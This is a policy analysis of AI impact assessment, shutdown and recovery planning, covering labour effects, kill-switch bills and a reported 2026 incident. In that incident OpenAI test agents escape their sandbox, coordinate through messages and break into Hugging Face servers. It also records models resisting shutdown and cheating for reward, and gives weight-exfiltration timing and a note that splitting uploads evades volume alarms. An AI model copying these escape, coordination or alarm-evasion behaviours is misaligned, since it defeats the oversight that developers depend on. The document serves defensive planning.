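The baseline is what would happen without the release. American officials expect the number of programmers to fall 6% from 2024 to 2034, according to the news site TechInformed. At about 0.6% a year, the customers would employ 99,400 programmers after a year without the release. This baseline is uncertain because, as Anthropic notes, such forecasts have been little better than simply extending past trends. If officials have already allowed for AI, using their figure also hides part of AI's effect.

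The next step is to identify the pathways by which the model could affect jobs. If it saves 10% of programmers' time, customers could employ fewer programmers, or they could order more software because it has become cheaper. The number of jobs is 99,400 × (1 − *s*) × (1 + *d*), where *s* is the share of time saved and *d* is the growth in demand for programming.

| Growth in demand | Jobs after a year | Difference from baseline |
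|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89,500 | −9,900 |
| 5% | 93,900 | −5,500 |
| About 11% | 99,400 | 0 |
| 20% | 107,400 | +8,000 |

Both the size and the direction of the effect depend on a quantity the developer can't measure before release. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) also stresses that high exposure to AI need not reduce demand for an occupation. The developer should therefore report the whole range, but it can base its plans on the loss of 5,500 jobs.

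To see who would be affected, suppose 12,000 programmers leave or retire each year. Without the release, customers would hire 11,400 replacements. With it, they could reach the lower number without dismissing anyone by hiring only 5,900, or 48% fewer. The whole loss would fall on job seekers, many of them recent graduates.

Payroll data suggest that this pathway is realistic. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no widespread job losses among millions of American workers up to June 2026. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that employment of young workers fell 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew 10% in the others, so the 19% gap does not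 mean that a fifth of the exposed jobs disappeared.

The cause of weak youth employment is still disputed. *The Capability Transfer* reports that the European Central Bank and the OECD attribute most of the weakness to the business cycle and skills mismatch. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites research in which the apparent effect of AI shrinks considerably after accounting for remote work, and other research that finds no distinct decline in junior hiring.

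The loss would be only partly reversible. If customers started hiring again two years later, they might choose new graduates over those who had missed out on a first job. The Council of Europe recommends considering measures in this order: avoid the harm, reduce it, restore people to their earlier position, and compensate them. The developer could avoid the harm by withholding the feature, or reduce it by spreading the release over two years, which would cut the first-year drop in hiring to about 24%. It could also pay for training places.

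The last step is monitoring, for which the unemployment rate would be a poor indicator. Anthropic estimates that its method could detect a rise in unemployment of about one percentage point among the most exposed quarter of American workers, or about 400,000 of roughly 40 million people. If all 5,500 people in this case became unemployed, the group's rate would rise by just over a hundredth of a point.

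### Scenarios and indicators for slow harms

The scenario of the escaped model had a first cause and a timeline in minutes. A slow harm may have neither, since it can result from thousands of reasonable decisions. Its scenario should cover months or years and include the point at which the harm becomes hard to undo. The programmers' case might continue like this:

| Time after release | Event | Indicator | Who could act |
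|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Customers stop filling junior vacancies. | Hiring of people aged 22 to 25, compared with less exposed jobs | The developer could slow the release. |
| 1 year | Graduates take other work. Unemployment hardly changes. | Share of graduates who find a job in their field | The government could fund training places. |
| 2 years | Fewer students apply for computing courses. | Applications | Universities could redesign the courses. |
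| 5 years | Hospitals and banks depend on code that few people can check. | Time needed to fill senior vacancies | New experts would take years to train. |

Triggers for a slow harm also need a comparison group, because a recession could reduce hiring everywhere. The developer might promise to pause the release if hiring of young people into jobs exposed to AI fell 15% relative to similar, less exposed jobs for two quarters in a row. Such a promise needs reliable data. Using a national survey, Anthropic found a 14% drop in the rate at which young people started exposed jobs, but the result was barely statistically significant. A trigger tied to that survey could easily miss a real decline or be set off by chance.

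Payroll records cover more people and arrive sooner. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* uses them to track employment by age and exposure to AI, and treats some groups of workers as a leading indicator for the rest of the economy. Comparing workers by exposure would still miss AI's effect if it reduced employment equally in every occupation, since no gap would appear.

Governments could also test their plans against much larger job losses. Anthropic describes a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment among the quarter of workers most exposed to AI doubles from 3% to 6%. If employers dismissed everyone in the most exposed tenth of the workforce, national unemployment would rise from 4% to 13%. A labour ministry could use these scenarios, which are not forecasts, to check whether its benefits system would cope.

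### Whether assessments change decisions

A thorough impact assessment may still change nothing. In the 1989 decision that ended the worst-case requirement in American environmental reviews, the Supreme Court held that agencies had to study a project's effects but not choose the least harmful option. California's environmental law, by contrast, generally forbids agencies to approve a harmful project if feasible measures would substantially reduce the harm. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws partly on that law in proposing a "Human Impact Statement" for algorithms, with a duty to prevent discrimination as well as report on it.

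A legal duty to reduce harm does not prove that harm falls, and finished environmental statements can't show whether it does. An agency may have improved the project while drafting the statement, or it may have written the statement to justify a decision already made. An AI developer could make its own review easier to judge by recording its release plan before the review begins, then noting every later change and the reason for it.

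Canadian officials have updated the criteria, requirements and scoring of their assessment since it became compulsory in April 2019 (World Privacy Forum, 2024). In the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, officials explain that IT departments often ran the early assessments, and that adding people from other fields improved the immigration agency's assessments. Their account is evidence that the assessments improved, but not that decisions changed as a result.

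Canada's federal register of AI systems, published in November 2025, contains 409 entries, and 86% of the systems serve internal purposes. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) found that the register's entries described the technology but left out much of the human judgement involved in using it. They warned that such disclosure could become a "performative compliance exercise". They did not study the impact assessments.

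New York City has struggled to enforce its law on hiring software. Since July 2023, employers that use such software to rank or select candidates have had to publish an independent audit for bias. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that only 19 audits appeared in the first six months and employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state's comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. The comptroller's team found 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

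New York's experience suggests that a weakly enforced duty produces little paperwork, but it is weaker evidence that the paperwork would have changed anything. The EU Code at least ties assessment to a decision, since a signatory may not proceed with a model if it finds the systemic risks unacceptable. But this rule does not help with a harm that the company has left off its list.

### Whether developers or governments should answer for the effects

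There are good reasons to make developers do at least part of the review. A developer knows what its model can do before anyone else does, and controls the model's price, features and speed of release. It can also see how customers use the model. For example, Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) combines usage records with a survey, launched in April, of how users think AI is changing their work.

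But a single developer has data only on its own customers. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) adjusted Anthropic's usage data to correct for who uses its product. Computing jobs had dominated the most exposed tenth of occupations, but after the adjustment the group shifted towards office, sales and customer service work. A review based on the original data might have studied the wrong occupations. Developers also have an incentive to choose the measure that makes their product look harmless.

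Responsibility is even harder to divide than the data. If a rival will release a similar model next month, the hypothetical developer can truthfully say that holding back its own would delay the job losses by only a few weeks. Every other developer could say the same, and then nobody would take responsibility for the total. Unemployment would rise enough for Anthropic's method to detect only after more than 70 releases had each put 5,500 people out of work, and separate reviews could dismiss the effect of each release as negligible.

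*EU AI Act*, a comment by the AI company Hugging Face on the first draft of the Code, objected to handling societal risks entirely at the model level, without regard to context. The objection is sound for effects that depend on how employers or officials use a model, but less convincing for facts that only the developer has, such as the results of tests on an unreleased model.

Governments can combine information from many companies, compare it with tax and payroll records, and pay for unemployment benefits or training. They also have a better claim than a private company to decide how much disruption is acceptable. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) shows that outsiders can monitor employment across an economy, but these data show harm only after it has begun.

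A sensible division of responsibility would require developers to report what their models can do and how customers use them, and to answer for choices they control, such as the speed of a release. A public body would set the baseline and estimate the total effect. In the programmers' case, the developer would report a 10% time saving for 100,000 people, and the labour ministry would add other developers' figures. The ministry would also need the power to act on the total, for example by requiring all the companies to release such features more slowly, so that none lost customers by waiting.

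## Fail-safe and shutdown plans for each risk

Each serious risk needs its own plan, because a single off switch can't deal with every way an AI model could cause harm. If a customer of the invented developer used its model to attack a hospital, switching off the whole service would stop the attack, but it would also cut off the other 39,999 customers. If a thief had already copied the weights, switching off the service wouldn't stop the thief from running the copy.

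No law in force requires developers to write such plans. California came close with SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Before training a model, developers would have needed the ability to shut it down fully and promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, but several American proposals revived the idea in the second half of 2026.

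### The parts of a plan

The plan for each risk needs a trigger, the evidence required, a decision-maker and a deputy, an action, a time limit, a list of side effects, and proof that the action works.

The trigger has to be as specific as the warning signs in a scenario. "The model behaves dangerously" is a poor trigger because two engineers looking at the same screen could disagree about whether it was met.

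What staff do when they are unsure of the danger depends on how much evidence the plan requires. It can require them to act only once they have confirmed the danger, or to act unless they can rule it out. The second rule suits harms that are fast and irreversible, provided that stopping the system causes little disruption. The deputy of the person who decides on a shutdown needs the same powers and passwords.

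The table shows how the invented developer might fill in these parts for four risks.

| | The model copies itself | Someone steals the weights | Users attack computer systems | Users seek biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A test machine sends out more than 100 gigabytes in total | Someone opens the full weights file without approval | An account attacks a system without its owner's permission | The model gives dangerous help despite its filters |
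| Evidence | The traffic record alone | The access record, and no good explanation within 10 minutes | The account's requests, or a complaint from the victim | A biologist's reading of the conversation |
| Who decides | A fail-safe acts first, then the engineer on duty; deputy: second engineer on call | Head of security; deputy: security officer on duty | Head of the misuse team; deputy: night-shift leader | Head of the misuse team; deputy: biology adviser on call |
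| Action | Cut the connection and stop every process in the test | Cancel logins, disconnect the storage and warn cloud providers | Suspend the account, and disable the ability if the attacks spread | Suspend the account, alert the authorities and repair the filter |
| Time allowed | 2 minutes | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Side effects | Lost test results | Staff can't work on the model | Honest security testers may lose a tool | Medical researchers may lose a tool |
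| Proof | A dummy file never gets out in full | Cancelled logins fail on every system | A suspended user can't return through a second account | The filter blocks reworded versions of the request |

The time limits differ because the harms develop at different speeds. Only in the self-copying case does a machine need to act before a person does. In the biological case, the user already has the model's answer, so the hour is mainly for warning people who could intervene.

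A wrong decision also does more harm in some columns than in others. Mistakenly stopping an internal test wastes a night's work, while mistakenly disabling a public capability affects thousands of customers, so the company can reasonably ask for more evidence before disabling one.

In laboratory tests, some models have interfered with attempts to switch them off, so no fail-safe or shutdown action should depend on the model's cooperation. Staff also have to rehearse these actions.

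### From throttling to stopping every copy

Under a graduated response, staff choose a step that matches the danger. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the US Congress, lists measures that the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider requiring. They fall into four broad steps:

1. Throttling slows the model's answers, limits access to it, or gives it fewer chips.
2. Restricting turns off one ability, such as web browsing, or cuts off particular accounts.
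3. Suspending makes the model unavailable to everyone for a time.
4. Shutting down stops every running copy.

Throttling gives staff time to investigate. If an attacker's agent tries 1,000 passwords a minute, slowing it to 10 a minute makes an hour of guessing take about four days. But taking away chips would do little against a model that had already begun to upload its weights, because upload speed depends on the network.

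Cutting off users works best when the harm comes from a few accounts. The bill would also require companies to be able to suspend a "use pattern", which could stop someone who keeps opening new accounts to do the same thing.

To stop every copy of a model, a developer needs a complete list of them. The list has to include the copies running in the public service, in internal tools and on test machines, as well as saved versions from earlier in training and other models built from the same weights. Only a few people may know about some of these, and a copy missing from the list will keep running.

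Staff shouldn't have to take the steps in order. An escape requires the last step immediately, at least on the test network, while a single abusive customer may never require more than the second.

### What a shutdown cannot undo, and what it breaks

People who have already downloaded a model's published weights can keep running the model, share it and remove its safeguards even after the download page is taken down. All four steps work only on computers owned by the developer or by a company willing to help.

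The main trigger for an open-weight model therefore has to come before publication. If the model fails a specified safety test, the company keeps the weights private. After publication, the company can do little more than warn likely victims and help them defend themselves. The *AI Kill Switch Act* hardly addresses this problem. It would cover companies that offer a model through a hosted or similar service, so a company that only published weights might fall outside it.

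Some other harms are just as permanent. A company can change a stolen password, but it can't make a thief forget a trade secret or a user forget instructions for growing a virus.

Stopping a widely used model causes harm of its own. A graduated shutdown plan is useful only if the company has built the means to carry out each step. Without those means, a narrow order can become a general shutdown, as happened in June 2026. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

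Business customers also have reason to prepare. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* advises technology managers to cover such interventions in their contracts with AI suppliers. A contract can settle who pays for an outage, but a hospital that relies on the AI would still need a way to keep operating during one.

The Kill Switch bill's measures include moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. The hypothetical developer might keep an older model ready for its 200 most critical customers, which would take far less computing power than a backup for all 40,000. The older model must not share the fault that caused the shutdown. If both models rely on the same compromised servers, for example, the backup will have to stop too.

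### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI described the events in a technical report on 26 August. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI switched off some safeguards for it to see the models' full abilities. The test machines had no direct internet access, but the agents, which were copies of the models working on their own, could fetch software through an internal service called Artifactory.

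OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents rarely gave up on these, and many looked for the answers elsewhere. They used Artifactory to leave messages for one another and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, though its commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

| Date in 2026 | Warning or event | Response |
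|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. | The leaders who handle the July outage are unaware of how significant the messages are. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects agents scanning the internal network. | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| 4–5 July | Artifactory fails, and staff find that someone has gained administrator control of it. | Staff rebuild the service. Tests resume on 7 July. |
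| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. | OpenAI does not notice. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. | Hugging Face detects and contains the intrusion. |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool detects unusual activity involving Artifactory accounts. | Staff begin stopping the tests five and a half hours later. |

Two weeks passed between the June alert and the first break-in at Hugging Face. By 27 June, staff had traced the scanning to the test and seen that agents were using Artifactory to move around the network. A plan that treated such movement as a shutdown trigger would have required them to stop the test. That might well have prevented the break-in, but agents had also learned to misuse Artifactory in training, so the same thing could have happened in a later test.

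Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. The company reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that AI tools had helped it spot the attack and analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial models for the analysis, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands, so it ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers. A shutdown plan that removed every model with hacking skills could therefore deprive defenders, as well as attackers, of useful tools.

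On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected its data. The companies discovered the connection three days later, when OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords in files that its agents had stored on another service. By then, the agents had run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

OpenAI also struggled to stop the agents on its own network. The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including the monitoring tool's credentials, and took control of part of the company's cloud infrastructure. An alarm or off switch needs to be somewhere the model under test can't reach.

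OpenAI blocked the test completely on 20 July. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using that family of research models was shut down, but on 29 July OpenAI found and stopped one more saved version. Stopping them all had taken ten days from the alert. OpenAI (2026) later updated its first public statement to add that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model and restricted researchers' access to it.

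The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, responded faster to a similar problem. OpenAI reports that the institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July while testing OpenAI's models and contained the activity within about an hour. The comparison is imperfect because agents at OpenAI had spread much further before the alert. Still, the institute's response shows that an organisation can stop such a test within about an hour of noticing a problem.

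Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) puts the number of agents involved at about 1,200. Staff could not have stopped so many one at a time. OpenAI is now building a tool to halt all tests of a given type across the company.

A developer can't rely on a model's own hesitation as a fail-safe. Some agents recognised that they might be doing wrong, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that reasoned it should not harm real infrastructure. That agent paused, but another then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

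OpenAI now expects on-call teams to pause an activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. The company is also working on a fail-safe that stops a test if nobody answers the alert. It says its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring methods after studying this incident, so they may work less well on an unfamiliar one.

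Other developers have had similar accidents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

### Twenty-seven minutes or 44 hours

The invented developer may have even less time than OpenAI did. At 10 gigabits per second, its 2-terabyte model takes about 27 minutes to copy out, as in the earlier scenario. At 100 megabits per second, a complete copy takes about 44 hours.

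Suppose an alert goes off as soon as the upload begins, and the company takes 65 minutes to decide what to do.

| Step | Minutes since the alert | Share sent at 10 gigabits per second | Share sent at 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer sees the alert | 5 | 19% | 0.2% |
| The engineer rules out an authorised transfer | 25 | 94% | 0.9% |
| The engineer reaches a manager | 40 | 100% | 1.5% |
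| The manager reaches the head of security | 50 | 100% | 1.9% |
| The head of security orders the cut-off | 65 | 100% | 2.4% |

The same people taking the same steps succeed easily on the slow connection but fail on the fast one, where the order comes 38 minutes too late. OpenAI's 30-minute rule would also be too slow there, even if staff saw the alert immediately.

The developer can shorten the chain by letting the engineer cut the connection first and investigate afterwards. If the engineer cuts it on seeing the alert, 81% of the file is still inside the company. A fail-safe that cut the connection at 100 gigabytes would act even sooner, after 80 seconds.

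A fail-safe will sometimes cut the connection unnecessarily. If that happened once a week and each interruption cost $20,000 in lost work, the company would lose about $1 million a year. In the earlier worst-case example, the fail-safe reduced the cost of an escape by $900 million. On those figures, the fail-safe is worth the interruptions if the yearly chance of an escape is above about 0.12%.

The developer can also slow the connection. The speed must stay below about 4.1 gigabits per second for the 65-minute chain to finish before the upload does, or below about 2 if the planners allow twice as long for delays. A limit of 100 megabits per second leaves a much larger margin for error. Even if the model compressed its weights to a quarter of their size, the upload would take about 11 hours, compared with less than 7 minutes on the fast connection. However, staff would need another, better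 guarded route for moving large files.

A slow connection also delays an alarm that depends on volume. At 100 megabits per second, 100 gigabytes take 2 hours and 13 minutes to leave. If the 65-minute chain started only then, the cut-off would come after about 3 hours and 18 minutes, when 7% of the file had been sent. The alarm must also count the total over several days. If it checked each transfer separately, the model could send its weights in 20 parts of 100 gigabytes without triggering the alarm.

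### The powers that governments might get

Four American proposals from 2026 would let a government order a shutdown or ask a court for one. None is law.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Trigger | Check on the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (introduced in July) | Secretary of Homeland Security | A "covered incident" has occurred | Request for reconsideration and court review, both after the order |
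| Anthropic's draft bill (October) | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable, imminent risk of a catastrophe of one of three kinds | The judge must agree first |
| California report (November) | The state of California | "An emergency" | The governor's summary names none |
| SAFE AI Act outline (November) | The federal government | "Serious and immediate danger" | The sponsors promise due process |

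Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act as H.R. 9917 on 23 July. It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from models trained with more than $100 million of computing power. These companies would have to be able to stop a model, cut off its users and suspend risky accounts, and to report covered incidents within 15 days. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

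A covered incident under the bill is any of these:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a model down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- a model's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, which includes a model gaining access to its own weights without permission

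The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware points out that a repeat of the OpenAI incident would therefore probably not trigger the emergency power. Lawyers could argue that a test ends once the model is inside another company's servers, but the wording doesn't settle this. A model kept for internal research might also fall outside the bill, because it has no customers and earns no revenue. The invented developer's escaped model is unreleased and starts copying itself during a test, so both problems apply to it.

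The poor fit may be partly due to timing, since the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in (Virtualization & Cloud Review, *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced*, 2026). Congress could fix the exclusion by limiting it to tests that stay within their intended environment.

Anthropic's draft has a narrower trigger. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), drawing on reporting by Politico, describes a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, and the department could then ask a judge to suspend the model. In 72 hours, the fast connection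 could send out 162 copies of the fictional developer's model.

California's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* on 18 November, and the governor's office summarised it in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under the report's proposals, companies would have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input. Unlike the two federal bills, the proposals would have the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies.

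The SAFE AI Act outline followed a day later. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Representative Sara Jacobs promised "targeted emergency authority" along with compulsory safety frameworks and incident reports. States could adopt stronger rules. The sponsors are still seeking advice on the text, which will have to define "serious and immediate danger". According to the Foundation for American Innovation, another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

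None of these powers could realistically stop the first copy in the running example, because 27 minutes is too short for an official to confirm the escape and consult colleagues or a judge. The law can help more at that stage by requiring the company to have a working fail-safe. A government order is more useful later, when a company refuses to stop a dangerous model or doesn't believe the warnings.

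### Vague triggers, abuse of power and due process

The Kill Switch bill defines loss of control so broadly that it could cover everyday faults. Outside testing, the definition includes any case in which a model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. OpenAI acknowledges that all current frontier language models sometimes cheat to earn a reward. A coding assistant that faked a successful result for a customer could therefore count as a covered incident, and the Secretary could find such an incident almost any day.

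The bill requires an order to be proportionate to the incident, so a minor fault would not justify a full shutdown. This limits how severe the Secretary's orders can be, but not how often the Secretary can issue them. The bill's yearly updates cover the definitions of companies and technologies, not of incidents, so Congress would need to narrow the definition of an incident. It could keep only the concrete examples, such as a model gaining access to its own weights.

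Numerical triggers have a different problem, which is that they can be hard to prove. The threshold in Anthropic's draft concerns expected harm, so a judge could act before anyone died, and critics are partly unfair when they say the draft lets companies decide how many deaths are acceptable. But the Commerce Department would have to convince the judge that casualties or damage on the specified scale were foreseeable and imminent. If a model had escaped and nobody knew what it would do next, the department might have no evidence for any particular number. A trigger based on the escape itself would be easier to prove.

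Officials could also abuse a shutdown power to punish a company that criticised them, or to help its rival. Under the Kill Switch bill, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but doesn't need their agreement. The order has no expiry date. A company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and the Secretary has five days to answer, with silence counting as a refusal. The order stays in force during that time. If it covered the invented developer's whole service, 40,000 customers could lose 6.7 million hours of service in that first week. The company can also go to a federal appeals court, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling.

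Supporters of a new law can reply that the government already stops models without clear rules. LawAI, a legal research group, criticised the June restrictions on Anthropic's Fable model as improvised from powers not designed for AI, with no due process for the company. A statute with fixed triggers, a written record and court review could restrain officials more than they are restrained now. This argument is weaker for the Kill Switch bill, which would leave the older powers in place. Anthropic's draft, by contrast, would bar other federal agencies from suspending models under its framework.

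The law could let officials order an immediate shutdown that would expire after 72 hours unless a judge confirmed it. Officials could then respond to an emergency before hearing from the company, but they would have to justify a longer shutdown while the evidence was fresh.

Ordinary disagreements between government testers and a developer don't need an emergency order. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's fictional *The Frontier Scenario*, government testers find that a model is more dangerous than its developer believed. They send a formal letter, and the company has seven days to respond. Meanwhile, it halts internal use of the model because its own published framework requires this. The scenario shows how fixed thresholds could reduce the number of cases that depend on an official's judgement. However, a story in which everyone cooperates is not evidence that the system would work,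 and the group campaigns for AI regulation and supports the Kill Switch bill.

DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) points out that a shutdown order still depends on the company's cooperation. The Kill Switch bill would fine a company up to $20 million for each day it defied an order. For the smallest company covered, 25 days of maximum fines would equal the $500 million in qualifying revenue. Tech Times UK reports that Anthropic's revenue is running at $65 billion a year, so the maximum daily fine would be about a ninth of its daily revenue.

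A fine would not stop copies of the model that had already escaped. Orders under the bill apply to the company responsible for the model, not to every cloud provider where an escaped copy might be running. In the written scenario, the Secretary could order the developer to shut down its model, which the developer would already be trying to do, but could not order the foreign provider to close the account.

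## Recovery plans

After stopping a dangerous model, a developer still has to find any copies it missed, repair the damage the model caused, help its customers resume work, and decide whether the model may ever run again.

Few laws or company policies deal with these tasks. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed 40 AI laws and other governance texts from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements on stopping an AI system, and none fully explained what to preserve afterwards or when the system could run again. Company frameworks also give little detail. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 50% for its incident procedures because the company promised to develop them rather than describing existing ones. Its framework also didn't mention sharing information with outsiders during an incident.

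### Policies that assume prevention will work

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that companies write their policies as if prevention will succeed. The policies have clear triggers for tightening safeguards, but they treat each hazard separately and focus mainly on what happens inside the company. One case they don't cover is a model that copies itself outside the company but can't improve itself, as in the running example.

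Even very good prevention will probably fail somewhere. Suppose each of ten developers has a 99% chance of avoiding a serious accident in any year. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one within ten years is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

Companies still have little reason to prepare when most of the benefit goes to others, and firm commitments would also reduce managers' freedom to decide later. Mengesha proposes three changes:

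- Companies would disclose how they would decide what to do once a trigger is met, as well as the trigger itself.
- Some triggers would depend on harm in the outside world, and not only on test results.
- Governments would build on agencies that already plan for deep uncertainty.

A public authority would put this into practice through a Scenario Response Registry. The authority would publish scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating when they would act, what they would do and what resources they had committed. For the escaped model, the developer might expect a foreign cloud provider to close an account within minutes, while the provider plans to close it only after receiving a court order. Anyone who read both plans would see the conflict before an accident.

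Nobody has tested such a registry, and Mengesha accepts that companies might file plans they couldn't carry out, or treat filing as sufficient preparation. One proposed remedy is a bond that a company would lose if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. The registry proposal is more useful for the first hours of a crisis than for what follows, because it sets no standard for when recovery is complete.

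### From preserving evidence to finding the cause

Staff should preserve evidence before they repair anything, because wiping a server also wipes the record of what the model did there. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure, recommends investigating the model, its prompts and answers, and the tools it could use. Stopping an escape still comes first, so staff can't wait for a complete record while the model's weights are being copied out.

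Investigators can't easily tell when they have found every stray copy of an AI system. As *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out, they can only measure a clean-up against the copies they have discovered. Two separate searches can help them estimate how many they missed. Suppose a search of cloud bills finds 30 copies and a search of network records finds 20, with 15 on both lists. The first search caught 15 of the second search's 20 copies, or 75%. If its 30 copies are also about 75% of the total, that suggests there are about 40. The searches have found 35 different copies, so about five are probably still undiscovered. The true number could be higher, because well-hidden copies may escape both searches.

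Lifting restrictions too soon could let a surviving copy of a model spread again. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) therefore separates containing a model from neutralising it. In one hypothetical case, a model hides pieces of its weights on people's home devices, along with a program that restarts it after detecting news that restrictions are being relaxed. That case is speculative, but a developer can guard against simpler versions by monitoring cloud accounts for some weeks after the last known copy stops running.

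Repairing damaged systems involves replacing every password the model could have read and rebuilding software from clean copies. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing in advance that an earlier version can be restored along with its settings, tools and stored data, since an old model may not work with data that a newer one has changed. Some actions need a second action to offset them, such as a refund for a mistaken payment.

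A recovery plan should call for warnings before repairs are finished or the incident is fully explained. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Hugging Face reported its break-in to the local police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. In the running example, the developer should call the payment company as soon as it learns that a copy has reached the company's servers, so that the company can disconnect them.

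Customers' contracts may settle what the developer owes them, but the 2,000 shops whose card payments failed have no contract with the developer. If each shop lost $1,500 in sales, the total would be $3 million, but few shops would sue over $1,500. Under the recovery plan, the developer could set aside money for the shops and give them a simple way to claim it.

Early explanations of an accident can be wrong. Perez notes that the first account of the Hugging Face attack described a single system straying from its test. A month later, investigators reported that agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that about 700 had joined the attack, apparently more to learn how the test's scoring program worked than to steal the answers. Safeguards based on the first account might have done little to stop agents from coordinating.

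### How banks plan for their own failure

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, nobody had a workable plan for closing it without spreading the damage. American law now requires large banks to write resolution plans, or living wills, that explain how they could go through bankruptcy in an orderly way. Most of the largest banks plan for only the parent company to go bankrupt. The parent would first give money to the subsidiaries that hold deposits and process payments, so they can stay open.

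The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) review the plans. They call a weakness a "shortcoming" if it raises questions about whether the plan is feasible, and a "deficiency" if it could undermine the plan. According to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce results of resolution plan review* (2024), the regulators found weaknesses in the 2023 plans of four of the eight largest banks: Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase.

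Quartz reports that the banks' plans for winding down derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate) fell short when regulators supplied different inputs and scenarios. A regulator could check an AI developer's recovery plan the same way. If the plan assumes the backup servers are clean, the regulator could ask for a version in which the model has reached them.

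The FDIC found a deficiency in Citigroup's plan, but the Federal Reserve found only a shortcoming, and under their rules the milder finding prevailed. Travis Hill, the FDIC's vice chairman, voted against the harsher finding. He explained in *Statement by Vice Chairman Travis Hill* (2024) that supervisors were already addressing the underlying data quality and control problems through enforcement actions. Citigroup also had an unresolved data shortcoming from its 2021 plan. Poor data could be just as serious for an AI developer, which can't restore its most critical customers first if it doesn't know who they are.

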